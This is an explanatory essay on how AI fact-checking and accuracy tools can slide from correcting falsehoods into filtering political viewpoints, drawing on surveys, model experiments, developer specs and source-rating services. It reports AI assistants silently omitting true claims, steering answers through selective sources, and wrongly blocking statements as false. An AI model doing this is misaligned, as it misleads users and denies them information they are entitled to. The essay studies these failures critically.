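An essay in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes a modern version of this case. It contends that American campaigns against disinformation first targeted foreign interference and then domestic dissent, such as disfavoured theories about the origin of COVID-19. The essay is a polemic, and it concedes that direct state censorship remains unproven. Its most useful example is "malinformation", a term for true information that might do harm, such as an accurate personal account of a vaccine's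 side effects. A tool that removes such an account isn't checking truth, and operators who describe the removal as fact-checking mislead users, even if they have good safety reasons for it.

Defenders of truth checking can reply that a private assistant's correction doesn't silence anyone, because the user can still hold the opinion, publish it, and look for support elsewhere. If a church's chatbot won't argue for atheism, atheists are no less free to speak. Mill would have accepted only part of this reply, because he feared social pressure as well as the law. Still, he worried mainly about people who suffer for expressing their opinions, and a chatbot's correction doesn't punish the user.

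The reply becomes weaker when a few assistants serve most of the population, because it relies on the user being able to look elsewhere. Suppose that each assistant has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly blocking a particular true claim. With ten assistants that make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them block it is one in ten billion. With two, it is one in a hundred. If those two use the same reference corpus and make the same mistakes, it is one in ten. Shared sources can therefore do as much damage as a small number of companies. (The numbers are invented, and newspapers, libraries and other people would remain available in any case.)

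Users are also unlikely to switch assistants over an answer they don't know is missing, so silent omission is much harder to defend than visible correction. A user who reads "some studies find job losses, but others don't" sees both the claim and the objection, and can investigate further. Where a few assistants dominate, the reply to Mill still supports corrections of this kind, but it offers little support for a check that silently removes the claim.

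### Agreeing that a claim is false

People can agree that a statement is false and still disagree about what to do about it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested this in a national survey of 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each respondent saw two false political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. After being told that independent fact-checkers had established that each headline was false, respondents said whether a social media company should remove it, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

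| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

Respondents still rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate despite the fact-checkers' verdict, and people in both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited them. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses from people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed, and half as likely to call removal censorship. The pattern also held for eight headlines that the two parties rated similarly for accuracy.

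Democrats' answers depended partly on which party a false headline favored, but Republicans' did not. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that favored Republicans and 64% of those that favored Democrats, while Republicans wanted to remove 34% of both. The difference was smaller, but still present, among Democrats who agreed that the headlines were false. Most of the gap between the parties seems to come from different attitudes to removal itself. These attitudes may reflect values or cues from party leaders, and Appel and colleagues note that both parties have championed free speech at different times.

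This evidence has some limits. People who accept a fact-checker's verdict may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't measure. The headlines all came from one fact-checking site, Snopes. According to Appel and colleagues' supplement, false headlines favouring Democrats were much scarcer there, so the team had to go further back to find enough. Attitudes may also have changed since 2021, as platforms changed owners and policies. But the main result also appears in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), where partisan differences over removal remained among people with accurate beliefs about the facts.

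Both studies concern posts by other people, and users may object less when a chatbot corrects its own draft. But even if an operator proves that a blocked statement was false, it still needs to justify blocking the statement instead of correcting it or adding a note.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets different rules for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several significant views, it should give the best arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely the view is accepted and how much evidence supports it. On moral questions, it should generally explain the context without taking a stance. It should avoid false neutrality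 where there is no valid opposing view, and it may say that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user.

Under these rules, a model should correct the date of Hastings, present the research on both sides of the employment claim, and decline to say whether the lost jobs are worth it. OpenAI also treats omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as forms of steering. In one of its examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. Refusing would break the rules, and so would describing the square's monuments without mentioning the 1989 massacre.

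Business customers can override much of this. OpenAI lets a customer instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. A later update to the Model Spec, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document sets out intended behaviour. OpenAI calls it partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

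Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes much the same approach as the company's prompt for Opus 5. The constitution reserves reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. A July 2025 version of the instructions xAI published for its chatbot, Grok, permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and directed the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

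All three companies want their models to follow the evidence, but they make different assumptions about whom to trust. OpenAI's rule gives weight to how widely a view is accepted, which will usually improve accuracy but will favour the established view when it is wrong. xAI's 2025 instruction has the model distrust the media, which helps it avoid mistakes that reporters share but makes it less accurate when they are right.

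### A test, and the cases it leaves open

An operator can often tell correction from suppression by splitting a draft into single claims and asking two questions about each. Does current evidence contradict the claim strongly enough that a competent person who wanted it to be true would have to give it up? Would the operator treat the opposite claim the same way if the evidence were reversed? If both answers are yes, correcting the claim is truth verification. Otherwise, the tool can still add context or mark the claim as uncertain, but blocking it as false risks filtering a viewpoint. The operator should also show users what it changed and why so that they can catch mistakes, although disclosure doesn't turn a viewpoint filter into a truth check.

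| Statement | What a truth check can do | What would filter a viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings was in 1065 | Replace the date and cite a source | Use the wrong date as an excuse to drop the argument around it |
| A higher minimum wage reduces young people's employment | Correct misquoted studies; add conflicting evidence | Block the conclusion, or demand more evidence for it than for its opposite |
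| Youth unemployment will rise | Check the current figures; flag unjustified certainty | Label the forecast false before the two years are over |
| The rise is worth the lost jobs | Check any facts offered in support | Treat the judgement as an error |

The test doesn't specify how many experts must agree, or how good their evidence must be, before a claim stops being contested. Almost any question has a few sincere dissenters, and an industry can pay others to dissent. Breaking news is also difficult, because early on there may be no good evidence for a claim that later turns out to be true. At that stage, it may be accurate to say that nobody has confirmed the claim but wrong to say that it is false.

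Some answers mislead without containing a false claim. A chatbot could list five accurate studies that found job losses and leave out five equally good ones that found none. Checking each claim separately would not catch the omission. Adding the missing studies would help, but choosing them raises the same problem as choosing a reference corpus.

The test is also hard to apply to words that both describe and judge. OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, which its models should clearly call wrong. Few people would object to those examples, but many opponents of abortion consider it a violation of the right to life, and many supporters consider a ban on it a violation of women's rights. Both groups could ask for the same exception, and no document in a reference corpus can show which should get it.

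## How can an accuracy tool drift against a viewpoint without anyone intending it?

An accuracy tool gets its standard of truth from examples labelled by people or other models, from its underlying language model, or from training that rewards true statements over false ones. Any of these can introduce a political lean that nobody on the project chose. A label that was right when assigned can also be wrong two years later. Researchers have run experiments on most of these possibilities, but few involved a chatbot that the public uses.

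### Labels borrowed from publishers

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes three ways to label training examples for a misinformation classifier. Experts can check single claims, judge whole articles, or rate publishers on their record. Checking claims gives better labels but is expensive. Rating publishers is much cheaper, because one rating labels every article on a publisher's website, and it has proved the most dependable way to build a large and varied dataset.

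Suppose a website with a poor record opposes raising the minimum wage. The dataset will mark its articles as misinformation, even an accurate summary of a study on job losses. If a respected newspaper that favours the increase misreports the same study, the dataset will mark that article as reliable. One such pair does little harm, but if most of the low-rated sites in the collection oppose the increase, that opposition will help predict the label, and a classifier will learn to use it.

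There is some evidence that labels and politics overlap in this way. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection. In one line of work on rating whole news sites, they found that credibility labels correlated strongly with scores for political bias. They also cite a study in which ratings of whole sources were poor substitutes for checking single articles, partly because an outlet can be good on one subject and bad on another. Another study they cite measured the share of misinformation in a collection of 2016 election news and got answers from 2% to 40%, depending on whose rating list it used.

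Low-rated sites may really be worse, so a correlation between credibility labels and politics doesn't prove that the labels are unfair. But a classifier trained on the labels can't distinguish a site's politics from its errors, and may not detect the errors at all.

Xiao and Mayer demonstrated this by rerunning a published classifier. It had scored 99.5% on a collection of 45,000 news stories, but all the true stories in its training data came from Reuters. They gathered 100 newer stories from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times, then falsified half of each set by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while leaving the style alone. Accuracy on the two edited sets was 51% and 49%, about as good as tossing a coin. (The breakdown of the errors is harder to trust. The classifier accepted 73% of the original Reuters stories, yet it reportedly rejected every unedited one in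 the second test.)

A classifier that recognises house style becomes politically biased if the outlets it favours lean one way, even if nobody designed it to be. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a typical classifier on a much broader range of publishers, and it still treated publishers of different political leanings differently. It also did worse on publishers that appeared less often in its training data, which would put small outlets at a disadvantage whatever their politics. But they found early signs that a larger and more varied dataset helps.

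An accuracy tool may also make more mistakes on a view that circulates mostly in people's own posts than on one that newspapers support. *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (Belanger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, points out that common social media datasets contain a lot of material from news organisations. When Belanger separated this material from ordinary users' posts, models generally classified the news material more accurately, though the margin varied by subject.

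Datasets of checked claims also tend to leave out opinions, because nobody can verify them. This is sensible for fact-checkers, but a classifier trained on such a dataset with only two labels, true and false, may have no examples of statements that should get neither. It will still label "A higher minimum wage is worth having even if some young people lose their jobs" true or false, presumably based on whichever checked claims the sentence most resembles.

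It's hard to say how many current products have these faults, because most of the classifiers in Xiao and Mayer's review are small and old, and commercial vendors generally don't release their training data. Some newer tools don't use publisher ratings. Qwen3Guard, for instance, learned largely from the votes of other Qwen models, so any leanings in those models could affect its judgments.

### The leanings of the underlying model

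Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the political leaning of a model's training text affects its later performance at fact-checking. They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and made four new versions by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning ones. They then trained the original and the four new versions to detect misinformation, using the same PolitiFact-rated examples and the same settings each time. Any systematic difference between the resulting classifiers should therefore come from the additional political text.

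| Extra training text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true items and the accuracy on false ones.)

The totals differ by less than three points, but the errors fell in different places. The left-trained classifiers were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more likely to miss it in outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-trained ones showed the opposite pattern. A developer who compared only the totals could miss this difference. The version trained on left-leaning news averaged about 91% on five right-leaning outlets and 87% on five left-leaning ones. That gap alone could mean that the right-leaning outlets' items were easier to classify. The reversal in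 the right-trained versions is better evidence that the training text mattered, because all the versions were tested on the same items.

In one example, a passage contained Donald Trump's 2016 claim that crime was reaching record levels. The original model and both left-trained versions marked it as fake, matching its label, but both right-trained versions passed it. In another, Bernie Sanders claimed that people in Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. That passage was also labeled fake, and only the left-trained versions passed it.

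The left-trained versions' slightly better totals could mean that left-leaning text made the model better at detecting falsehoods, or that it made the model's judgments more like those of PolitiFact's staff. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses PolitiFact's ratings as the truth. Feng and colleagues also found that combining the partisan versions raised balanced accuracy to 90.9%, higher than any single version, which suggests that some of the errors were one-sided enough to cancel out.

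This experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because a developer today would be more likely to give a large model documents and instructions than to retrain RoBERTa, and nobody would deliberately train a fact-checker on partisan forums. But text that isn't openly about politics can also shift a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models trained further on left-coded or right-coded writing about a single subject, such as economics or music. The study compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of Americans. After left-coded writing about music, a model was closer to left-leaning respondents than to right-leaning ones by 0.076, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Left-coded writing about economics had almost the same effect (0.073), while right-coded writing about economics nearly removed the gap (0.008). Left-coded training on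 either subject moved answers about gun policy and sexual harassment.

These are changes in opinions, and a model could change its opinion on guns without becoming a worse fact-checker. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) measured verdicts directly. They gave models claims that PolitiFact had already rated, attached an invented social media profile to each one, and changed only the poster's job. Before its second stage of training, the model OLMo-2 32B was slightly more likely to believe a line cook or warehouse lead than an accountant or company vice-president. After training based on the open Tülu-3 recipe, it was slightly more likely to doubt the cook or warehouse lead. A second model trained with the recipe also became more suspicious of lower-status posters, but Meta's own training of the same starting model did not have this effect.

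In OLMo-2, the reversal happened during training on example chats. The model could already identify the job before this training, so the training changed how the model used that information. It seems very unlikely that anyone designed the training recipe to do this.

The effect was under one percentage point. In the final true-or-false verdicts, the training mostly removed the earlier leniency towards lower-status posters and didn't produce a clear bias against them. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested in October 2026 doubted lower-status posters more. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of drift can happen, and mildly reassuring about its size. But it concerns jobs, and a training recipe could affect trust in political groups by a different amount.

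### Training for truth

Tuning language models towards answers that people prefer seems to move many of them to the left politically. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that open models were close to neutral before tuning and further left after it. But developers tune for several things at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so this result doesn't show which one caused the shift.

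Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness by training reward models on nothing else. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit false answers from language models.
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
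- About 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated for the study.

In each case, the reward model learned to score a true statement higher than a false one paired with it. Fulay and colleagues used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

They then asked GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one says that clean energy subsidies waste taxpayers' money. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, even though the reward models had been trained only to prefer truth to falsehood. The gap was usually wider in larger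 models.

The direction depended on the topic. Adding the study's overall coefficient for political leaning to the coefficient for each topic gives these gaps, in units of reward that have no fixed meaning outside the experiment:

| Topic | Side that scored higher | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Minimum wage | Left | 0.01 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
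| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |

#### Looking for the cause

One possible explanation was that the truth datasets contained political content. Fulay and colleagues searched them for political keywords and read the matches. They found some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other three datasets. Little of it took a side, though one science question gave human actions as the main cause of recent global warming. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found very little political content. The team removed the political items it had found before training the reward models, so those items can't explain the result.

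The other possible cause was writing style. If false statements in a dataset use the word "not" more often, and right-leaning political statements do too, a reward model could give the right-leaning statements lower scores because of their wording. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that uses only the frequency of words and of sequences of up to three words. If wording were the cause, this model should show a similar lean. It did on the generated facts, where style may well explain the lean. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the full reward models.

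So the cause of most of the lean remained unknown. One possible cause is the text Pythia learned from before it was trained for truth. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this idea by showing that reward models built on different starting models inherited different values from them, even when the source and amount of training data were controlled. Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia, so their study couldn't detect such an effect. Repeating it with several families of models would take fairly little computing time, since they estimate that all their training runs took about 20 hours on a graphics card.

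The political statements might also be a cause. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and it may not have written them equally well. When the team had another model judge the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is a call for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one is a more sweeping claim that marriage should "only" be between a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A large model might react to a sweeping tone that a count of three-word runs would miss.

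Fulay and colleagues also didn't train the same Pythia models for an unrelated purpose, such as preferring polite answers, which would have been a useful comparison. They list the effect of other objectives as an open question. Three public reward models that other teams had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. It is therefore possible that truth training adds nothing and that almost any reward model would show the lean.

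#### Is the lean just accuracy?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, thinks a left-leaning bias is unavoidable and nothing to worry about. Hagendorff argues that an honest model has to follow the best evidence, and that people on the far right are more likely to reject the evidence on climate change and vaccines. On this view, a model that corrects these errors will look left-leaning, and making it look neutral would make it less honest. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, and also argues that developers' ideas of harm and fairness are closer to left-wing values than to conservative ones such as loyalty and respect for authority.

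The argument is convincing for a claim such as "vaccines don't reduce severe illness", which an operator shouldn't let through just to keep the political totals even. But the argument doesn't fit Fulay's results very well. If respect for scientific evidence caused the lean, the largest gap would be expected on climate change, where the evidence is strongest, yet the gap on labour unions was about three times as large. Many of the paired statements also express values, such as whether abortion should be legal. Neither side's statement is more accurate on these questions, so accuracy can't explain why a reward model scores one side higher.

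Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the study. *Only a Little to the Left* found that size made little difference to the lean of open chat models, whereas Fulay and colleagues usually found a stronger lean in larger reward models. The two studies measured different kinds of model in different ways, so both could be right, but the lean may not keep growing with size. Fulay and colleagues also didn't use their reward models to train a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the lean would reach a user.

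### Labels that go out of date

Some labels become wrong because the world changes. If the minimum wage rises from £12 to £12.50 in April, a classifier that learned in March to mark "the minimum wage is £12.50" as false will keep getting that claim wrong for as long as it stays in use. Mistakes like this don't usually favour a side.

An accuracy tool can drift against a viewpoint when the evidence changes but the tool's training labels do not. Suppose that early studies of a new minimum-wage law find no job losses, and fact-checkers reasonably label "the new law has cost young people jobs" as false. Two years later, better data shows losses. A classifier trained on the old labels will keep flagging the claim, and everyone it flags will be on the side that turned out to be right. Old labels therefore tend to favor whatever view was established at the time, which may be left-wing on one subject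 and right-wing on another.

PolitiFact's reversal on Barack Obama's healthcare promise shows how a label can become outdated. A classifier trained on the 2008 rating would have learned that "you can keep it" was true, and might still have accepted the promise as true years after events had disproved it, an error that would have favoured the Democrats.

Researchers use old labels. About half of the papers on checking single claims in Xiao and Mayer's review relied on PolitiFact's ratings or on LIAR, a fixed set of those ratings published in 2017. Of the papers on whole articles, 44% used public datasets released years before the research began. Lists of unreliable websites also age quickly. According to a survey that Xiao and Mayer cite, half of 283 misinformation sites lasted about four years or less, and some lists still include sites that have closed.

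How much this matters is uncertain, because old data isn't necessarily wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their classifier performed better on articles from different years than they expected, as long as the publishers stayed the same. However, their labels came from ratings of publishers, so the test couldn't detect a claim that had gone from false to true. There seems to be little research on how often that happens or which side it tends to hurt.

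Search can reduce the problem for a chatbot that checks its answers against current documents, but it doesn't update a guard classifier or a reward model, which will keep applying the old labels until someone retrains it. Operators could record each label's date and recheck those on disputed subjects, which would be tedious but not technically difficult.

### When one side shares more falsehoods

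When a fact-checking system flags one party more than the other, people often accuse it of bias. The system may have drifted, but a neutral system would also flag one party more if that party made more false statements, and the two situations can look identical from outside.

In this invented example, a tool checks 1,000 statements from each of two parties. It catches 80% of each party's false statements. It treats Party A the same way throughout. The last two columns give alternative explanations of what happened to Party B.

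| | Party A | Party B, if it makes more false statements | Party B, if the tool is harsher on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| True statements | 900 | 700 | 900 |
| False statements flagged | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| True statements flagged | 45 | 35 | 195 |
| **Total flagged** | **125** | **275** | **275** |
| Share of true statements flagged | 5% | 5% | 22% |

Either way, the tool flags Party B 275 times and Party A 125 times. If Party B makes more false statements, the tool has wrongly flagged the same share of each party's true statements, 5%. If the tool is harsher on Party B, it has wrongly flagged 195 of that party's true statements, more than four times as many as Party A's. Because the totals are identical, someone has to check the statements independently, without using the labels the tool learned from, to find out which of these happened.

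Party A could complain even about the neutral tool, because 36% of the party's 125 flagged statements were true, compared with 13% of Party B's. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between two kinds of fairness.

Equal totals don't prove that a tool is fair either. Suppose Party B makes 300 false statements, and the operator, worried about complaints, adjusts the tool until it flags 125 statements from each side. If the tool still wrongly flags 35 of Party B's true statements, it catches only 90 of Party B's 300 false ones, or 30%, compared with 80% for Party A.

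#### What happened on Twitter

Mosleh and colleagues applied this reasoning to real suspensions in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. On its own, this ratio of more than four to one looks like strong evidence of bias.

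But the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites before the election. Mosleh and colleagues first measured quality by asking eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 sites. Because fact-checkers may lean left, the team also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties, and the result was much the same. It held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to MIT Sloan. The team found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included people in 16 countries.

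The balanced raters are the strongest part of the study because they make it hard to attribute the difference in sharing to the fact-checkers' politics. But the study doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. Twitter could suspend an account for many reasons, and the researchers say their analysis doesn't rule out bias. They also note that these politically active users don't represent Americans in general, and that the pattern could differ at another time. The study also rated websites rather than claims, so it has the same problem as the datasets that label articles by their publisher.

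Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, addressed that weakness by looking at individual posts. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts that received helpful notes, and smallest on the economy, at 64%. Users still chose which posts to write notes on, but the result is hard to attribute to a small group of left-leaning experts.

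Both studies make it unreasonable to treat a higher rate of flags against Republicans as proof of bias. They matter much less for the experiments with RoBERTa and Pythia, because those compared models or statements under controlled conditions. For example, all of Feng's classifiers checked the same items, so the differences between them can't come from one party sharing more falsehoods.

For chatbots on social media, the available evidence is closer to the Twitter suspensions than to those experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* analyzes about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. AlDahoul and Zaki cite this work as finding that the assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. The posts may have been less accurate, the assistants may have been harsher on them, or both. Comparing ratings of different posts can't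 distinguish between these explanations, so AlDahoul and Zaki kept each claim the same and changed only who appeared to have posted it.

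## Who decides which sources count as authoritative?

Several organisations share the decision. A search company ranks pages. The developer can favour some sites, block others and pay certain publishers for their articles, and a business customer can add a list of its own. Some of these companies buy ratings from firms that score news sites. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have an influence too, because developers train models on the encyclopaedia and chatbots cite it. The model then picks a few pages from whatever has got through. (In China, the state also publishes a list of approved news sources.)

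### From search results to citations

A search engine can't look up which pages are true, so it ranks them by signs of relevance or quality, such as links from other sites. Google also pays people to judge whether its results come from expert and trustworthy pages. It uses their scores to decide whether a change to its ranking is an improvement, but the scores don't directly move a page up or down. Google's written guidance to these raters therefore has some effect on what a chatbot can find through Google.

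Publishers also have a say. A newspaper can refuse to let AI companies copy its pages, while a political campaign has an incentive to leave its site open. Some publishers sell access instead. Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* describes how these deals started with the Associated Press in 2023 and grew from a few to a large number, including many with leading English-language publishers. The deals give a chatbot lawful access to good journalism, but they probably favour large publishers, since no developer will negotiate with every local paper. They also don't guarantee careful citation. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

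A business customer can narrow the range of sources much further. Truth Search AI, for example, runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity, but Donald Trump's platform Truth Social can limit the sources the search tool uses.

For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races during the 18 days before the November 2026 midterm elections, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common, even when answering the same question on the same day. Around a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites, while Claude almost never cited either. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls.

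Neither habit is obviously wrong. A campaign site is the best evidence of what a candidate promises, but poor evidence of whether the promise would work. The model also affects which sources it finds, because it writes the search queries. A search for polls, for example, is unlikely to return a good article about a candidate's tax plan. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls.

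Each model also drew most on a different news outlet: GPT on AP, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on the New York Times. Grok's result is surprising because xAI's 2025 instructions told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. OpenAI has a deal with AP, but AP also covers every race and is free to read, so the study can't show that the deal explains GPT's result.

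*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed over 366,000 citations in 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. Only 9% of the citations were to news sources. These news citations were concentrated among a few outlets and had a pronounced liberal lean, though few went to outlets with low credibility. Neither the politics nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected which answers users preferred, so competition for users may not correct the lean.

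Fox News reports that conservative critics, including the right-leaning Media Research Center, accuse chatbots of drawing on left-leaning outlets and silencing opposing views. The citation data supports the first claim. The second needs more evidence, because a chatbot can use a left-leaning newspaper to report accurately what a conservative senator said. The lean could also arise because the search engine ranked liberal outlets higher, conservative outlets blocked the crawlers, or the models passed over conservative pages that the search had returned. An investigator would need the full list of returned pages to distinguish these causes, but a citation study usually has only the pages that the model cited.

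#### Campaign material that looks like news

In October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports NPR's finding that the Beacon looks like a local newspaper but had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 answers, about half of NPR's test. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. Conservatives have also used this method, on a larger scale, through the Metric Media network, which has run hundreds of sites that resemble local papers.

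Every sentence in those 16 stories could be true, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. A grounding check would also pass an answer that repeated them. The publisher's identity misleads the user, and only a check on publishers would catch that. This is the best argument for rating sources as well as claims.

### How NewsGuard scores a publisher

NewsGuard, a New York company founded by journalists, rates news sites and sells the ratings. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria. For each one, a site gets all of the points or none.

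| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
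| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst trained as a journalist examines the site and drafts a report called a Nutrition Label, which explains each pass and fail. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review the label before publication, and the label lists the people who worked on it. NewsGuard aims to repeat the review at least once a year. It describes sites scoring below 60 as unreliable.

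The scoring has some odd effects. A site that fails only the two largest criteria scores 60 and counts as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections as well and score 47.5. But a site that has never published a falsehood can score 57.5 if it issues no corrections, mixes news with opinion, and hides its owner, editors and writers. An operator that blocks everything under 60 would remove that site's accurate articles because of its publisher's editorial and disclosure practices. There can be good reasons to do that, as the Kalamazoo Beacon shows, but the operator shouldn't describe it as removing falsehoods.

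Some of NewsGuard's criteria are easy to check, such as whether a site names its owner, but the ones that carry the most points require judgement. NewsGuard doesn't mark a site down for an opinion, but it does check factual statements in opinion pieces, and it treats a story as egregiously misleading if, for example, the story leaves out extensive evidence that overwhelmingly contradicts its claim. Suppose a business magazine reports every study that finds job losses after a minimum-wage rise and ignores the rest. One analyst might see this as a legitimate, openly declared point of view, while another might see it as cherry-picking. The first analyst has the better reading of the rules, because the evidence on minimum wages is too divided to overwhelmingly contradict the magazine, but the site's rating still depends a lot on which analyst is assigned to it.

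#### From a label to a filter

NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers developers two sets of data. The first contains ratings of 35,000 news and information sources, which developers can use to drop low-scoring sites from the training data or from search results before the model reads them. The second is a catalogue of false claims that records how each one appears and where it has spread, so that software can recognise it in a draft answer. Microsoft was an early customer. NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024) describes an arrangement under which both sets could inform the output of Microsoft's chatbot.

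On its FAQ page, NewsGuard denies that it restricts speech and describes its work as "informing and empowering users, not censoring or blocking content". That is a fair description of its browser extension. Since May 2026, as NewsGuard announced, the extension has shown a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites, and users can ignore the score. The description is much less fair when a developer uses the same ratings to remove low-scoring pages before the model writes its answer, because the user then sees neither the pages nor their scores.

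NewsGuard now sells a filter of this kind. Its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws on more than 12,000 sites and excludes any that score below 60, promote provably false claims, or belong to hostile foreign states. NewsGuard is at least open about these rules, and users presumably choose the chatbot because of them. It also plans to share revenue with the publishers it cites. Stelter's *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* presents this as an attempt to fix unreliable sourcing and unpaid journalism together. NewsGuard has always refused fees from the publishers it rates, which protects it from one conflict of interest, but sharing revenue creates a new difficulty because its scores will help determine which publishers it pays.

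### The charge of bias and the dispute with the FTC

NewsGuard gives low scores to several outlets popular with American conservatives. One America News scores 22.5 out of 100, according to Courthouse News. Newsmax, another conservative outlet with a low rating, has long accused NewsGuard of bias. The left-wing site Consortium News has complained too. It sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a court dismissed the case, according to NewsGuard's (2026) petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency.

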